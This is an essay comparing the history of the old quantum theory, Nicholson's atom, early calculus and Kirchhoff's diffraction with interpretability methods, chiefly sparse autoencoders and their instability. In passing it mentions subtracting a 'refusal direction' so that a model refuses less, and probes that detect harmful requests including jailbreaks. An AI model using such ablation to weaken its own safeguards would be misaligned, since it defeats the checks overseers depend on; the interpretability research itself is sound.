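| Frequency of the orbit | Frequency of a jump | Bohr, 1913 |
| Square of a vibration's amplitude | Probability of a jump | Ladenburg, 1921 |
| Derivative d/dJ, where J is the phase integral | Difference between two states, divided by h | Kramers and Van Vleck, then Born, 1924 |

The third replacement is easiest to see for the frequency of the electron in hydrogen. With J = nh, the energy levels are E = −h³R/J². In classical mechanics the frequency of an orbit is the derivative of its energy with respect to J:

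dE/dJ = 2h³R/J³ = 2R/n³.

Replacing the derivative with a difference gives

[E(n) − E(n − 1)]/h = R[1/(n − 1)² − 1/n²].

The first expression is the frequency of the orbit, and the second is the frequency of a spectral line. For n = 3 they are 2.4 × 10¹⁴ and 4.6 × 10¹⁴ per second, and the latter is the frequency of the red line. As in Bohr's 1913 argument, they nearly agree for large n, where the difference in the second expression is almost a derivative.

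The classical formula for dispersion is also a derivative with respect to J, so its translation is a difference between two sets of terms:

(e²E/4π²m) × [sum of f/(ν_up² − ν²) − sum of f/(ν_down² − ν²)].

The first sum covers all jumps to higher states and the second all jumps to lower ones. We can check the formula with a charge on a spring, where f equals n + 1 for the jump between states n and n + 1. In state 4, the upward jump contributes 5 and the downward jump contributes −4. Both jumps have the same frequency, so they add up to exactly one of Lorentz's oscillators.

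In Lorentz's theory, a term with a minus sign would have meant an oscillator with negative mass. Van Vleck, then at the University of Minnesota, gave a better explanation, which was that light also stimulates atoms in higher states to emit, so one observes the difference between upward and downward jumps. Experiments could not yet detect the negative terms, so they were a prediction, which Ladenburg and Hans Kopfermann confirmed in neon in 1928.

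Kramers had justified the formula only for large n and assumed that it held for every state. The correspondence principle did not require this choice, because the orbital frequency 2R/n³ also agrees with classical physics at large n, as do any number of frequencies between it and the line frequency. Choosing among them required Ladenburg's measurements.

Kramers pointed out in July 1924 that the formula contains only quantities that describe jumps between states. He had needed orbits to derive it, but others could use it without believing that the orbits existed.

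### A failed rival: the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory

Kramers's formula did not explain how an atom could respond at the frequencies of jumps it was not making. Bohr, Kramers and the young American John Slater offered an explanation in 1924. Slater had suggested that waves guide particles of light. Bohr did not believe in particles of light, so he and Kramers kept only the waves.

In their theory, an atom in a stationary state contains a set of "virtual oscillators", one for each jump it could make, and these send out waves continuously. The waves take no energy from the atom and affect only the probability that this atom or another one will jump. One atom can therefore drop to a lower state without any other atom gaining the energy, and energy and momentum are conserved only on average, over many jumps.

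The meaning of "virtual" was never very clear. Bohr recommended the words "virtual" and "communicate" to Pauli before the paper was finished, and Pauli replied that he had tried to guess its content from them and failed. But experimenters could test one consequence of the theory. When X-rays scatter off electrons, their frequency drops and the electrons recoil. If light consists of particles, each scattered X-ray should come with a recoiling electron at the same moment, whereas if energy is conserved only on average, the two events should usually happen at different times.

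Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger in Berlin used one counter for the X-rays and another for the electrons. In April 1925, a year after the theory appeared in English, they reported that the two counters' signals coincided to within about a thousandth of a second. In Chicago, Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon photographed electron tracks and found that the direction of each recoil matched the direction of the scattered X-ray. Bohr wrote that there was nothing to do but give "our revolutionary efforts as honourable a funeral as possible".

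Kramers's dispersion formula was unaffected, although many people had thought that it depended on the theory. Kramers had published it using the vocabulary of virtual oscillators, and he and Heisenberg wrote in their longer paper that experimental confirmation of its results would support the new theory. Duncan and Janssen show that the formula came before the theory, though some historians later described it as an application of the theory. According to a letter of Slater's, Kramers had the formula before Slater arrived in Copenhagen in December 1923. The oscillators also predated the theory, since Ladenburg and Reiche had described them in 1923, at Bohr's suggestion, as "substitute oscillators". Pauli noted in a 1925 paper that the formulas concern averages over many events, so they hold whether or not energy is conserved in each one.

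The same is true of the refusal direction. If subtracting it reduces refusals, that measurement stands even if the proposed explanation turns out to be wrong.

### Heisenberg translates the quantum condition

Kramers had translated the end result of a classical calculation, and in the summer of 1925 Heisenberg translated its starting point, the position of the electron. In classical physics one can write the position of an orbiting electron as a sum of vibrations, each with an amplitude and a frequency. Heisenberg replaced these vibrations with a table that has one entry for each pair of states. The entry for states 3 and 2, for instance, has the frequency of the red line and an amplitude that determines the line's brightness. He kept Newton's laws of motion but changed what the symbols in them stood for, which is why he called the paper an *Umdeutung*, or reinterpretation.

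The quantum condition ∮p dq = nh refers to a single orbit, so Heisenberg could not use it as it stood. Instead he translated the change in the phase integral from one state to the next. For a charge on a spring that swings with amplitude D, the phase integral is J = 2π²mν₀D². Differentiating both sides with respect to J gives 1 = d(2π²mν₀D²)/dJ. Replacing the derivative with a difference divided by h turns this into

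h = 2π²mν₀ × [D²(n + 1, n) − D²(n, n − 1)],

where D(n, n − 1) belongs to the jump between states n and n − 1.

This condition gives only the steps by which D² increases. The starting point comes from the lowest state, n = 0, which has no jump downwards, so its downward amplitude must be zero. It follows that D²(n, n − 1) = nh/(2π²mν₀). Classically the energy is 2π²mν₀²D². In the new scheme each state takes part in two jumps, one up and one down, and the energy depends on the average of their squared amplitudes:

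E = ½[(n + 1) + n]hν₀ = (n + ½)hν₀.

When Heisenberg replaced a property of one orbit with properties of the two neighbouring jumps, the missing half quantum followed, so he did not have to add it as a separate assumption.

For an atom with one electron, the same translation leads to a sum rule. The f values for all upward jumps, minus those for all downward jumps, add up to 1. In hydrogen's lowest state, the jump to n = 2 contributes 0.416, jumps to all higher bound states contribute 0.149, and jumps that free the electron contribute 0.435.

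Willy Thomas in Breslau and Werner Kuhn in Copenhagen had independently found this rule in a different way. When light has a very high frequency, the forces inside the atom hardly matter and the electron should respond as if it were free. Kramers's formula gives that response only if the f values add up to 1. The agreement gave Heisenberg more confidence in his translation.

Van Vleck had found the rule before any of them, but he mentioned it only in a 1924 footnote and called the idea of using it "tempting (but probably futile)". The rule seemed to conflict with measurements of X-ray absorption and to require jumps to states with negative quantum numbers.

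### Born and Jordan find the matrices

To solve problems more complicated than a spring, Heisenberg had to multiply his tables. The frequencies of spectral lines add up along a chain of jumps, so the frequency for 3 → 1 is the sum of those for 3 → 2 and 2 → 1. To find the entry for 3 → 1 in a product XY, he therefore added X(3, k) × Y(k, 1) over every intermediate state k. With this rule, XY and YX can differ, which bothered him.

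Born recognised it as the standard rule for multiplying matrices. He also saw that Heisenberg's sum rule becomes much simpler if one uses momentum instead of velocity. It is then the diagonal part of

pq − qp = h/(2πi),

where q is the matrix for position, p is the matrix for momentum and i is the square root of −1. Jordan proved that the off-diagonal entries of pq − qp are zero. For ordinary numbers pq − qp is always zero, so the equation shows where Planck's constant enters the new mechanics.

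Duncan and Janssen suggest that Heisenberg missed this because he was thinking about velocities and because he had inherited from dispersion theory the habit of writing upward and downward jumps as separate sums, which hides the matrix product.

### What survived

| Part of the old theory | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Stationary states and hν = E₁ − E₂ | Kept. |
| Einstein's probabilities for jumps | Kept, and physicists could now calculate them from the theory. |
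| Kramers's dispersion formula | Kept unchanged. |
| Hydrogen's energy formulas | Kept, but with new meanings for the quantum numbers. |
| Newton's equations of motion | Kept in form, with matrices in place of ordinary numbers. |
| Virtual oscillators | Absorbed into the theory as the entries of the position matrix. |
| ∮p dq = nh | Replaced by pq − qp = h/(2πi), and kept as an approximation once physicists had added the missing halves. |
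| Electron orbits | Dropped, except as an approximation for large quantum numbers. |
| Energy conservation only on average | Refuted. |

Kramers could derive his dispersion formula only for systems with regular, repeating motion, which excludes most of the motion in helium. The formula remained valid in quantum mechanics, where it also holds for helium. It does not refer to orbits, so the limits of the orbit calculation did not apply to it.

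This suggests checking whether a rule still refers to the doubtful part of the theory behind it. The check would have picked out Kramers's formula in 1924, but it would have missed Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula, which also survived even though its quantum numbers described the shapes of orbits.

Heisenberg proposed a different test in his 1925 paper, that a theory should contain only observable quantities. By Heisenberg's later account, Einstein told him in 1926 that this was nonsense, since the theory determines what is observable. Heisenberg came to agree, and wrote in 1943 that only from the completed theory can we tell which quantities are truly observable, so the test is of limited use to anyone who doesn't yet have that theory. Duncan and Janssen think it helped in 1925 only because dispersion theory had already cast doubt on one particular unobservable quantity, the orbit.

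### Did the rules or their failures lead the way?

Duncan and Janssen argue that matrix mechanics grew out of the part of the old theory that worked. They think the problems of helium and the Zeeman effect mostly added to the confusion, and that the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory played only a minor role. Capellmann instead emphasises the break with the past. On this account, physicists went through 25 years of trial and error before they gave up the ideas that nature changes continuously and obeys deterministic laws. Capellmann credits Einstein with laying the foundations and Born with the decisive step of treating chance as basic to every elementary process.

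Both accounts are partly right. The formulas descend from the old theory in steps that readers can check line by line, but the idea that jumps are fundamentally random does not follow from any of the three replacements. Capellmann goes too far, however, in saying that physicists had to abandon the whole system of classical concepts. Duncan and Janssen show that Heisenberg deliberately kept the classical laws and reinterpreted the quantities in them.

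Some evidence also suggests that the failures contributed more than Duncan and Janssen allow. In an interview in the early 1960s, Heisenberg recalled that the phase integral had sometimes needed an extra half and sometimes not, which made him feel that only differences between states mattered. The halves had come up in the kind of problem where the old rules were failing. However, he was speaking almost forty years later, and his 1925 paper does not mention the halves as a reason.

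Van Vleck's case is probably the most informative. By the summer of 1924 he had Kramers's formula, the translation rule and the sum rule, and two years earlier he had seen the old theory fail on helium in his own calculation. Yet he kept using orbits, and even wrote the probability of a jump as an average over the forbidden orbits between the two allowed ones. Having the right formulas and knowing about a serious failure were evidently not enough to make him give up orbits.

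Duncan and Janssen suggest that Van Vleck was at a disadvantage because he worked far from Bohr and Pauli, who had prepared Heisenberg to give up orbits. In December 1924 Pauli wrote to Bohr that physicists must not put atoms "in the shackles of our prejudices", and gave electron orbits as his example. Pauli had worked on H₂⁺ and the Zeeman effect, so the old quantum theory's failures on those problems may well have influenced Heisenberg through him. The failures gave Heisenberg a reason to stop believing in orbits, and he could use dispersion theory to calculate without them.

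## Three comparison cases: Nicholson's atom, the early calculus and Kirchhoff's diffraction

Historians have studied the old quantum theory closely because quantum mechanics grew out of it, which makes it a biased sample. If most rules that work without justification lead nowhere, a famous exception will make them look more trustworthy than they are. Three other cases help to test its lessons: Nicholson's atomic theory, which matched real spectra using elements that do not exist; the calculus before it had a rigorous foundation; and Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction, whose assumptions cannot all be true.

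### Nicholson's imaginary elements

By 1911 astronomers had seen bright lines in the light of nebulae and of the solar corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere. The lines matched no element on Earth, so astronomers attributed them to unknown elements called nebulium and coronium. The English mathematician John William Nicholson proposed that four kinds of "primary" atom exist in space and that ordinary elements are built from them. In his model, each primary atom had a ring of electrons circling a small positive nucleus, with four electrons in nebulium and five in protofluorine. The light came from vibrations of the ring, as classical physics required, and not from electrons jumping between orbits.

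If four electrons circle a charge of 4e in a ring, Newton's laws allow each to oscillate up and down through the plane of the ring at 0.92, 1 or 1.15 times the orbital frequency. The laws don't fix the ring's size, so a measured spectral line has to set the scale.

In June 1912 Nicholson added Planck's constant. He concluded that the ring's angular momentum was a whole multiple of h/2π, a year before Bohr used the same condition. When an electrical attraction holds a ring together, its orbital frequency is proportional to 1/L³, where L is the angular momentum. The wavelengths should therefore grow as L³. *Solar Corona*, a web page on the coronal lines, gives Nicholson's formula as

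λ = a(n + μ)³,

where n is a whole number and a and μ are constants, so the cube roots of the wavelengths rise in equal steps.

The theory seemed to work very well. *Nicholson's wrong theories and the advancement of chemistry* (Oxford University Press, 2014) credits it with explaining many unassigned lines in the corona and the nebulae and with predicting some unobserved ones. One of the predicted lines, at 435.3 nm in the nebulae, was the subject of a 1912 note by Nicholson, which the biographical article *John William Nicholson* lists among his papers. In 1913 Bohr acknowledged the excellent agreement (Hon and Goldstein, *Constitution and Model*, 2014). But he objected that the ring's frequency depends on its energy and would drift as the ring radiated, so the ring could not emit a sharp line. The theory also could not account for Balmer's series.

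None of the primary atoms exists. In the late 1920s Ira Bowen identified the strongest nebular lines, at 495.9 and 500.7 nm, as light from oxygen that has lost two electrons. *early days of planetary nebular theory* explains that astronomers already doubted nebulium because the periodic table had no room for another light element. The coronal lines took longer to identify; Edlén (1945), in *The Identification of the Coronal Lines*, attributed nearly all of their light to iron and nickel atoms that had lost between 9 and 15 electrons. In both cases the atoms take so long to emit these lines that collisions in a denser gas would usually prevent the emission. An oxygen atom in a nebula takes about 100 seconds on average to emit the light.

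### How much freedom did Nicholson have?

Nicholson also added up the weights of his primary atoms to match the weights of the known elements. The four primary weights were 0.51282, 1.008, 1.6281 and 2.3615. Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2021), in *Why Was Nicholson's Theory So Successful*, prove that sums of these numbers come within 0.1 of every number above about 3. They list nine sums between 3.03 and 4.04, with less than 0.2 between neighbouring sums. Adding more atoms of weight 1.008 repeats the pattern indefinitely. An invented element of weight 50.5 could consist of one coronium, one nebulium and 48 atoms of weight 1.008, for a total of 50.52. A match to within 0.1 was therefore no evidence for his theory, although a much closer match for a light element would have been some evidence.

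This proof does not apply to the spectral lines, which were harder to fit. But besides fitting the constants, Nicholson could choose which primary atom produced a line, whether it was neutral or charged, which vibration was involved and which whole number n to use. To judge the matches, one has to know how many lines the theory could have produced. Suppose, for illustration, that it could produce 50 lines spread between 350 and 650 nm, and that anything within 0.3 nm of one counted as a match. The matching ranges would cover 30 of the 300 nm, so about one observed line in ten would match whatever its source.

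A correct prediction is better evidence than a fit, because nobody can adjust a theory to match an unseen line. But it counts for less if many other predicted lines failed to appear. There were also warning signs about Nicholson's theory. According to *Solar Corona*, he soon found that protofluorine could not account for the corona's brightest line, the green one at 530.3 nm. Better measurements did not improve the formula's fit, and some of the lines he had used turned out not to be coronal. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) reports that in 1918 he calculated an atomic weight of 1.31 for nebulium, 20% below his 1911 figure.

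Edlén had far less freedom. Laboratory measurements in the extreme ultraviolet gave a gap of 15,687 cm⁻¹ between two levels of iron that has lost nine electrons, close to the red coronal line at 15,683 cm⁻¹. Nobody had a direct measurement for iron that has lost thirteen electrons, so he extrapolated from lighter atoms with the same number of electrons and got a value that matched the green line. The same extrapolation gave the position of a nickel line, and the corona has a line there, at 360.1 nm. Rough calculations of the lines' brightness also agreed satisfactorily with observations.

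Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its new predictions come true. Nicholson's theory shows that this test can give a false positive if one counts only a few successes. Researchers face the same danger when they search for a refusal direction. With 30 layers and five prompt positions to choose from, they have 150 candidates, and the best will look good partly by luck. They need to test it on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

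Scerri (2021), in a chapter on why Nicholson's theory succeeded despite its inconsistencies, calls it wrong in almost every respect. The main exception is the quantised angular momentum, which Bohr acknowledged and which survives in quantum mechanics. The Oxford University Press article compares this to evolution, in which useful variations spread and others die out, and concludes that no scientific development is really right or wrong. The analogy may explain why physicists kept Nicholson's one idea and dropped his proposed elements, but it does not explain why the theory matched the spectral lines and would be little help in deciding whether to believe in nebulium.

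### The early calculus

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed the calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Leibniz published his version in 1684. To find how fast x² changes, one increases x by a tiny amount o and divides the change in x² by o:

[(x + o)² − x²]/o = (2xo + o²)/o = 2x + o.

Then one sets o to zero, which leaves 2x. The answer is right, but the earlier division by o is legitimate only if o is not zero. George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and bishop, attacked this reasoning in 1734 and mocked the vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities".

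A rigorous foundation took well over a century. Augustin-Louis Cauchy based the calculus on limits in the 1820s, and Karl Weierstrass made the definition fully precise a few decades later. On this definition, the derivative is 2x because the quotient gets as close to 2x as we like for any small enough nonzero o. For example, it is within 0.001 of 2x when o is below 0.001. The calculation never divides by zero or sets o to zero. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals can also be used consistently if the last step rounds 2x + o to the nearest ordinary number.

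Skilled users had rarely gone wrong in the meantime, partly because they cancelled o before setting it to zero. The reverse order gives 0/0, which is obviously useless. Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, model the practice with the same method they later applied to Bohr, keeping the two assumptions about o in separate groups. Users could also check the answer with ordinary arithmetic. At x = 3 the quotient is 6.1 for o = 0.1 and 6.001 for o = 0.001, so it is clearly approaching 6. Geometry and mechanics supplied many more problems with known answers.

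Berkeley's own explanation was that two errors cancel. Over a step o, the curve y = x² rises by 2xo + o², while its tangent rises by only 2xo. Treating the curve as its tangent is one error, dropping o² is another, and the two are exactly equal. The dropped terms are always the gap between the curve and its tangent, so the errors cancel for every smooth curve. The later diagnosis of Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula also found cancelling errors, but those cancelled for an electron in hydrogen and would not have cancelled for a pion.

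Mathematicians did get into trouble when they carried their habits over to infinite sums. In 1821 even Cauchy stated that if continuous functions add up to a definite sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum rises steadily to π/2 as x approaches π and then drops abruptly to −π/2. Mathematicians' experience with finite sums had not led them to expect this. The rigorous definitions mattered most in such cases, because mathematicians could use them to identify the extra condition the theorem needed. They didn't change results such as the derivative of x².

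### Kirchhoff's impossible boundary

When light passes through a small opening, it spreads out and forms bright and dark bands, an effect called diffraction. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for the pattern. He started from a theorem that gives the light wave at any point inside a closed surface if one knows the wave's amplitude everywhere on the surface and how quickly it changes perpendicular to the surface. Nobody knew these values for a surface running along the back of a screen with an opening in it, so Kirchhoff assumed them. In the opening, he took both to be what they would be without the screen. Directly behind the solid part of the screen, he set both to zero.

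The resulting formula treats every point of the opening as the source of a small wave and adds the waves together. For light of 656 nm and a slit 0.1 mm wide, it puts the first dark band on a wall one metre away at 6.6 mm from the centre of the pattern. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, describe the formula as supremely accurate as long as the opening is several wavelengths wide and the source and observer are both several wavelengths from it.

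But Kirchhoff's assumptions were inconsistent. A single-frequency wave along a line has the shape A cos kx + B sin kx, where k depends on the wavelength. If the wave is zero at x = 0, then A is zero, and if its slope is also zero there, then B is zero, so there is no wave anywhere. Likewise, if the light and its rate of change are both exactly zero on a patch behind the screen, the space behind the screen must be completely dark. Henri Poincaré noticed the conflict in 1892. Kirchhoff's formula also fails to reproduce the values he assumed in the opening.

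Dropping one of the two assumptions behind the screen removes the contradiction. This gives two consistent theories, named after Lord Rayleigh and Sommerfeld, and Kirchhoff's prediction is exactly the average of theirs. For light that arrives head-on from a distant source and leaves at an angle θ, the three differ only in a factor that multiplies the amplitude:

| Theory | Factor | At the first dark band (0.4°) | At 60° |
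|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh–Sommerfeld, amplitude fixed | cos θ | 0.99998 | 0.5 |
| Kirchhoff | (1 + cos θ)/2 | 0.99999 | 0.75 |
| Rayleigh–Sommerfeld, rate of change fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At small angles the choice of theory hardly matters. Saatsi and Vickers add that in many circumstances Kirchhoff's inconsistent theory fits experiments better than either consistent theory, so making a rule consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate.

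More puzzlingly, Kirchhoff's assumptions are not even roughly true. He assumed that the amplitude of the light is uniform across a slit, but under James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which describe light as an electromagnetic wave, it ripples strongly for one direction of polarisation. In 1966 Erich Marchand and Emil Wolf derived exactly Kirchhoff's formula from consistent assumptions that include light scattered by the edges of the opening. Their wave in the opening also has peaks and troughs. As with Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula, the same predictions follow from two very different accounts.

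Geoffrey Brooker later explained why the mistake does so little harm. The difference between Kirchhoff's uniform wave and the real one is roughly a ripple that repeats once per wavelength. A pattern that repeats at a distance d sends light out at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/d. If d equals λ, the angle is 90°, so the ripple sends its light along the screen and almost none of it towards the observer. Brooker concluded that "Nature has been unusually kind to us". Kirchhoff could not have known this. He reached his formula through physically plausible assumptions that turned out to be wrong, not by trial and error.

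Physicists avoided the contradiction by ignoring the formula's results close to the screen. Vickers points out that they never believed all the assumptions, because these describe an infinitely thin and perfectly opaque screen. Bohr's contemporaries had a harder problem, since they had no comparable way to tell which of their premises were idealisations.

### Checks, lifespans and successors

| Rules | Main checks | Time in use | What replaced them |
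|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson's atom | Lines and atomic weights, many of them also used to build the theory | Less than ten years | Bohr's atom, and later highly ionised oxygen, iron and nickel as the source of the lines |
| Early calculus | Arithmetic, geometry and mechanics | About 150 years in its original form | Limits, which kept nearly all the results |
| Kirchhoff's diffraction | Measured patterns behind many kinds of opening | Since 1882, and still in use | Maxwell's equations in principle, with a consistent derivation of the same formula |
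| Old quantum theory | Spectra, and later helium and dispersion | About 25 years | Quantum mechanics |

Inconsistency does not distinguish Nicholson's failure from the two successes, because Scerri calls Nicholson's theory highly inconsistent too. The variety of the checks seems to matter more. Anyone could try the calculus on a new problem whose answer was known in some other way, and experimenters could test Kirchhoff's theory by changing the width of a slit or the distance to the wall. Nobody could weigh a sample of nebulium or change the conditions in a nebula. Mathematicians and physicists also eventually explained why the false steps in the calculus and in Kirchhoff's theory do little harm, and these explanations show where the rules stop working. But both explanations came long after people had begun to rely on the rules, so the lack of one is weak evidence against a new rule.

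We can't estimate a success rate from these cases, because philosophers discuss them for their combination of striking results and bad premises, and nobody has counted the rules that gave poor results and disappeared. Saatsi and Vickers note that their colleagues write mostly about a handful of cases and leave much of science unexamined. They also argue that Kirchhoff's luck depended on a peculiarity of diffraction, in which many different waves in the opening produce the same pattern, and that such luck may not recur elsewhere. Their argument is reasonable, but it also makes his success weak evidence about rules in other fields.

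Even a random sample of three rules would be far too small to estimate how often such rules survive. If two of the three survived, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 9% to 99%. To estimate it properly, someone would have to list the candidates before knowing how they turned out, for example every atomic model published between 1900 and 1913, including those only specialists now remember. Interpretability researchers could start such a list today with all the methods published in one year, and record in advance what would count as a failure.

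## Sparse autoencoders: a working method whose assumptions conflict with its results

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the assumption that a network's activations are sums of separate features. Much of the evidence against that assumption now comes from their own work with SAEs. Physicists had a similar experience in 1916, when they applied the quantum conditions to hydrogen in two coordinate systems and got two different sets of orbits. But only some of the problems found with SAEs contradict the method's assumptions. Others only show where the method works poorly, or come from using it badly.

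### How the method works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations of one layer, h, and computes a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so the decoder adds up directions, with the entries of z as the amounts. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible over a large body of text:

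loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The penalty is often the sum of the entries of z, weighted by α. The popular TopK version usually has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

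For a small example, suppose a layer has two neurons but the network needs to represent three features: that a request mentions weapons, that it is in French, and that it contains computer code. Two neurons give a flat plane, and three directions fit into it at 120° to one another:

- weapons: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87).

If a request activates the weapons feature with strength 2 and neither of the other features, the activations are (2, 0). Suppose the SAE has learned these three directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with all constants set to zero. The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The function σ turns the negative numbers into zeros, so z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0).

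If weapons and French are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the original activations. Packing three features into two neurons therefore works well only if they rarely occur together.

The loss includes the penalty because the same activations can be described in many ways. The three directions add up to zero, so (2, 0) is both 2 × weapons and 3 × weapons + 1 × French + 1 × code. Both descriptions reconstruct it exactly, but the entries of z add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the first has the lower loss.

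Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, fix one entry of z at a chosen value, run the decoder, and add back the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, so this adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the activations. That direction serves as a steering vector, and finding it requires no labelled examples.

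### What the usual reading assumes

People often read the dictionary as a list of the concepts a network uses. That reading makes four assumptions:

- Features are linear. Each one has a single direction, and the activations are a weighted sum of these directions.
- Features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.
- Features are indivisible. A feature is not itself a combination of smaller features.
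- There is a definite list of features to find, which does not depend on the SAE.

The decoder and the penalty build in the first two assumptions, but no term in the loss represents the last two. An SAE gets a low loss whenever it can rebuild the activations from a few directions, even if the network's later layers don't use them.

The method has had successes. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they fixed it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called Sieve, in which features for regular expressions (a notation for searching text) helped with a practical coding task.

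These successes require much less than the four assumptions. The bridge experiment requires only that one direction has a reliable effect. Some researchers hoped for more, such as looking through all of a model's features to check that it will never lie, which would require a complete list of features.

### Different runs find different features

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If there is a definite list of features, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the same text in the same order, then paired features between the two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs. They counted a feature as shared if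 both its encoder and decoder directions lay within about 46° of its partner's. This criterion is generous because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. With a larger dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Across nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so bigger SAEs do not seem to bring researchers closer to a single list of features. The older design with a penalty was more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap with smaller dictionaries.

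Many of the unshared features still looked meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which passages would activate it. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

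Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller, unstable group in almost none. Deleting unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted. Unstable features also tended to have shallower descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

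Together, the unstable features still filled roughly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every run. This can happen if, for example, part of the activations varies within a plane, equally often in every direction. A dictionary that covers this plane would work just as well if it were rotated by 20°, so the seed determines which version the training reaches. When Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data whose true features they knew, the SAEs likewise recovered the region those features occupied but not the features themselves.

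Hydrogen's orbits were ambiguous in much the same way, because they depended on the choice of coordinates. The question of which ellipses were real had no answer, and the question of which SAE has the right features for one of these regions may not have one either.

### Features that split, merge or form a circle

The small example also shows how a dictionary can merge two features. Suppose every request that mentions weapons is also in French, with both features at strength 1, so the activations are (0.5, 0.87) each time. With separate directions for weapons and French, the entries of z add up to 2, while a single direction along (0.5, 0.87) gives the same activations with one entry of 1. The merged feature therefore has the lower loss, even if later layers of the network treat weapons and French separately.

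The features an SAE learns also depend on its dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that a larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one. For example, if an SAE has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion", the first may not respond to "lion". Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on another SAE's decoder directions. The second SAE broke down features that had looked basic, and represented one for Einstein as a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

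This means we can't say how many features a network has until someone chooses a dictionary size. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants useful categories, since people also sort animals into broad groups like mammals and narrower ones like dogs.

The days of the week raise a different problem. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that several language models represent the days as points on a circle, in order. Neighbouring days are 360°/7, or about 51°, apart, so adding two days means turning by about 103°, which takes Saturday to Monday. When the researchers changed the position on the circle, the models' answers to questions about adding days changed accordingly.

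A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE can rebuild it, for example with seven directions, one for each day. But a list of seven separate features leaves out the order of the days, which the model uses in its arithmetic. To recover the order, someone has to compare the angles between the directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles by looking for groups of SAE features that belonged together, so the method provided evidence against its assumption that each feature has a single direction.

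### Plausible features in untrained networks

An SAE produces far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They show the model passages in which a feature is active and ask it to explain the feature. They then use another prompt to test whether the explanation helps to distinguish words that activate the feature from words that do not. A high score on this test seems to show that the feature is meaningful.

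Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, either replacing the weights with random numbers or keeping the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on the activations and scored 100 features from each. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger ones. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

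The control suggests that features can score highly just by responding to a particular word. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers, so a direction that responds to that word can survive many layers of random processing. An explanation such as "the word *percent*" then gets a high score. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks did respond mostly to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, the features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

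As with Nicholson's matches to atomic weights, a high explanation score means little until researchers know how often a network without any learned concepts would produce one. Comparing scores against that baseline takes little effort, and it exposes a weakness in how people have judged SAEs rather than in the SAEs themselves.

### Losing to simpler methods

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe did better than probes that used SAE features. The gap was clearest on kinds of requests absent from the training data, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

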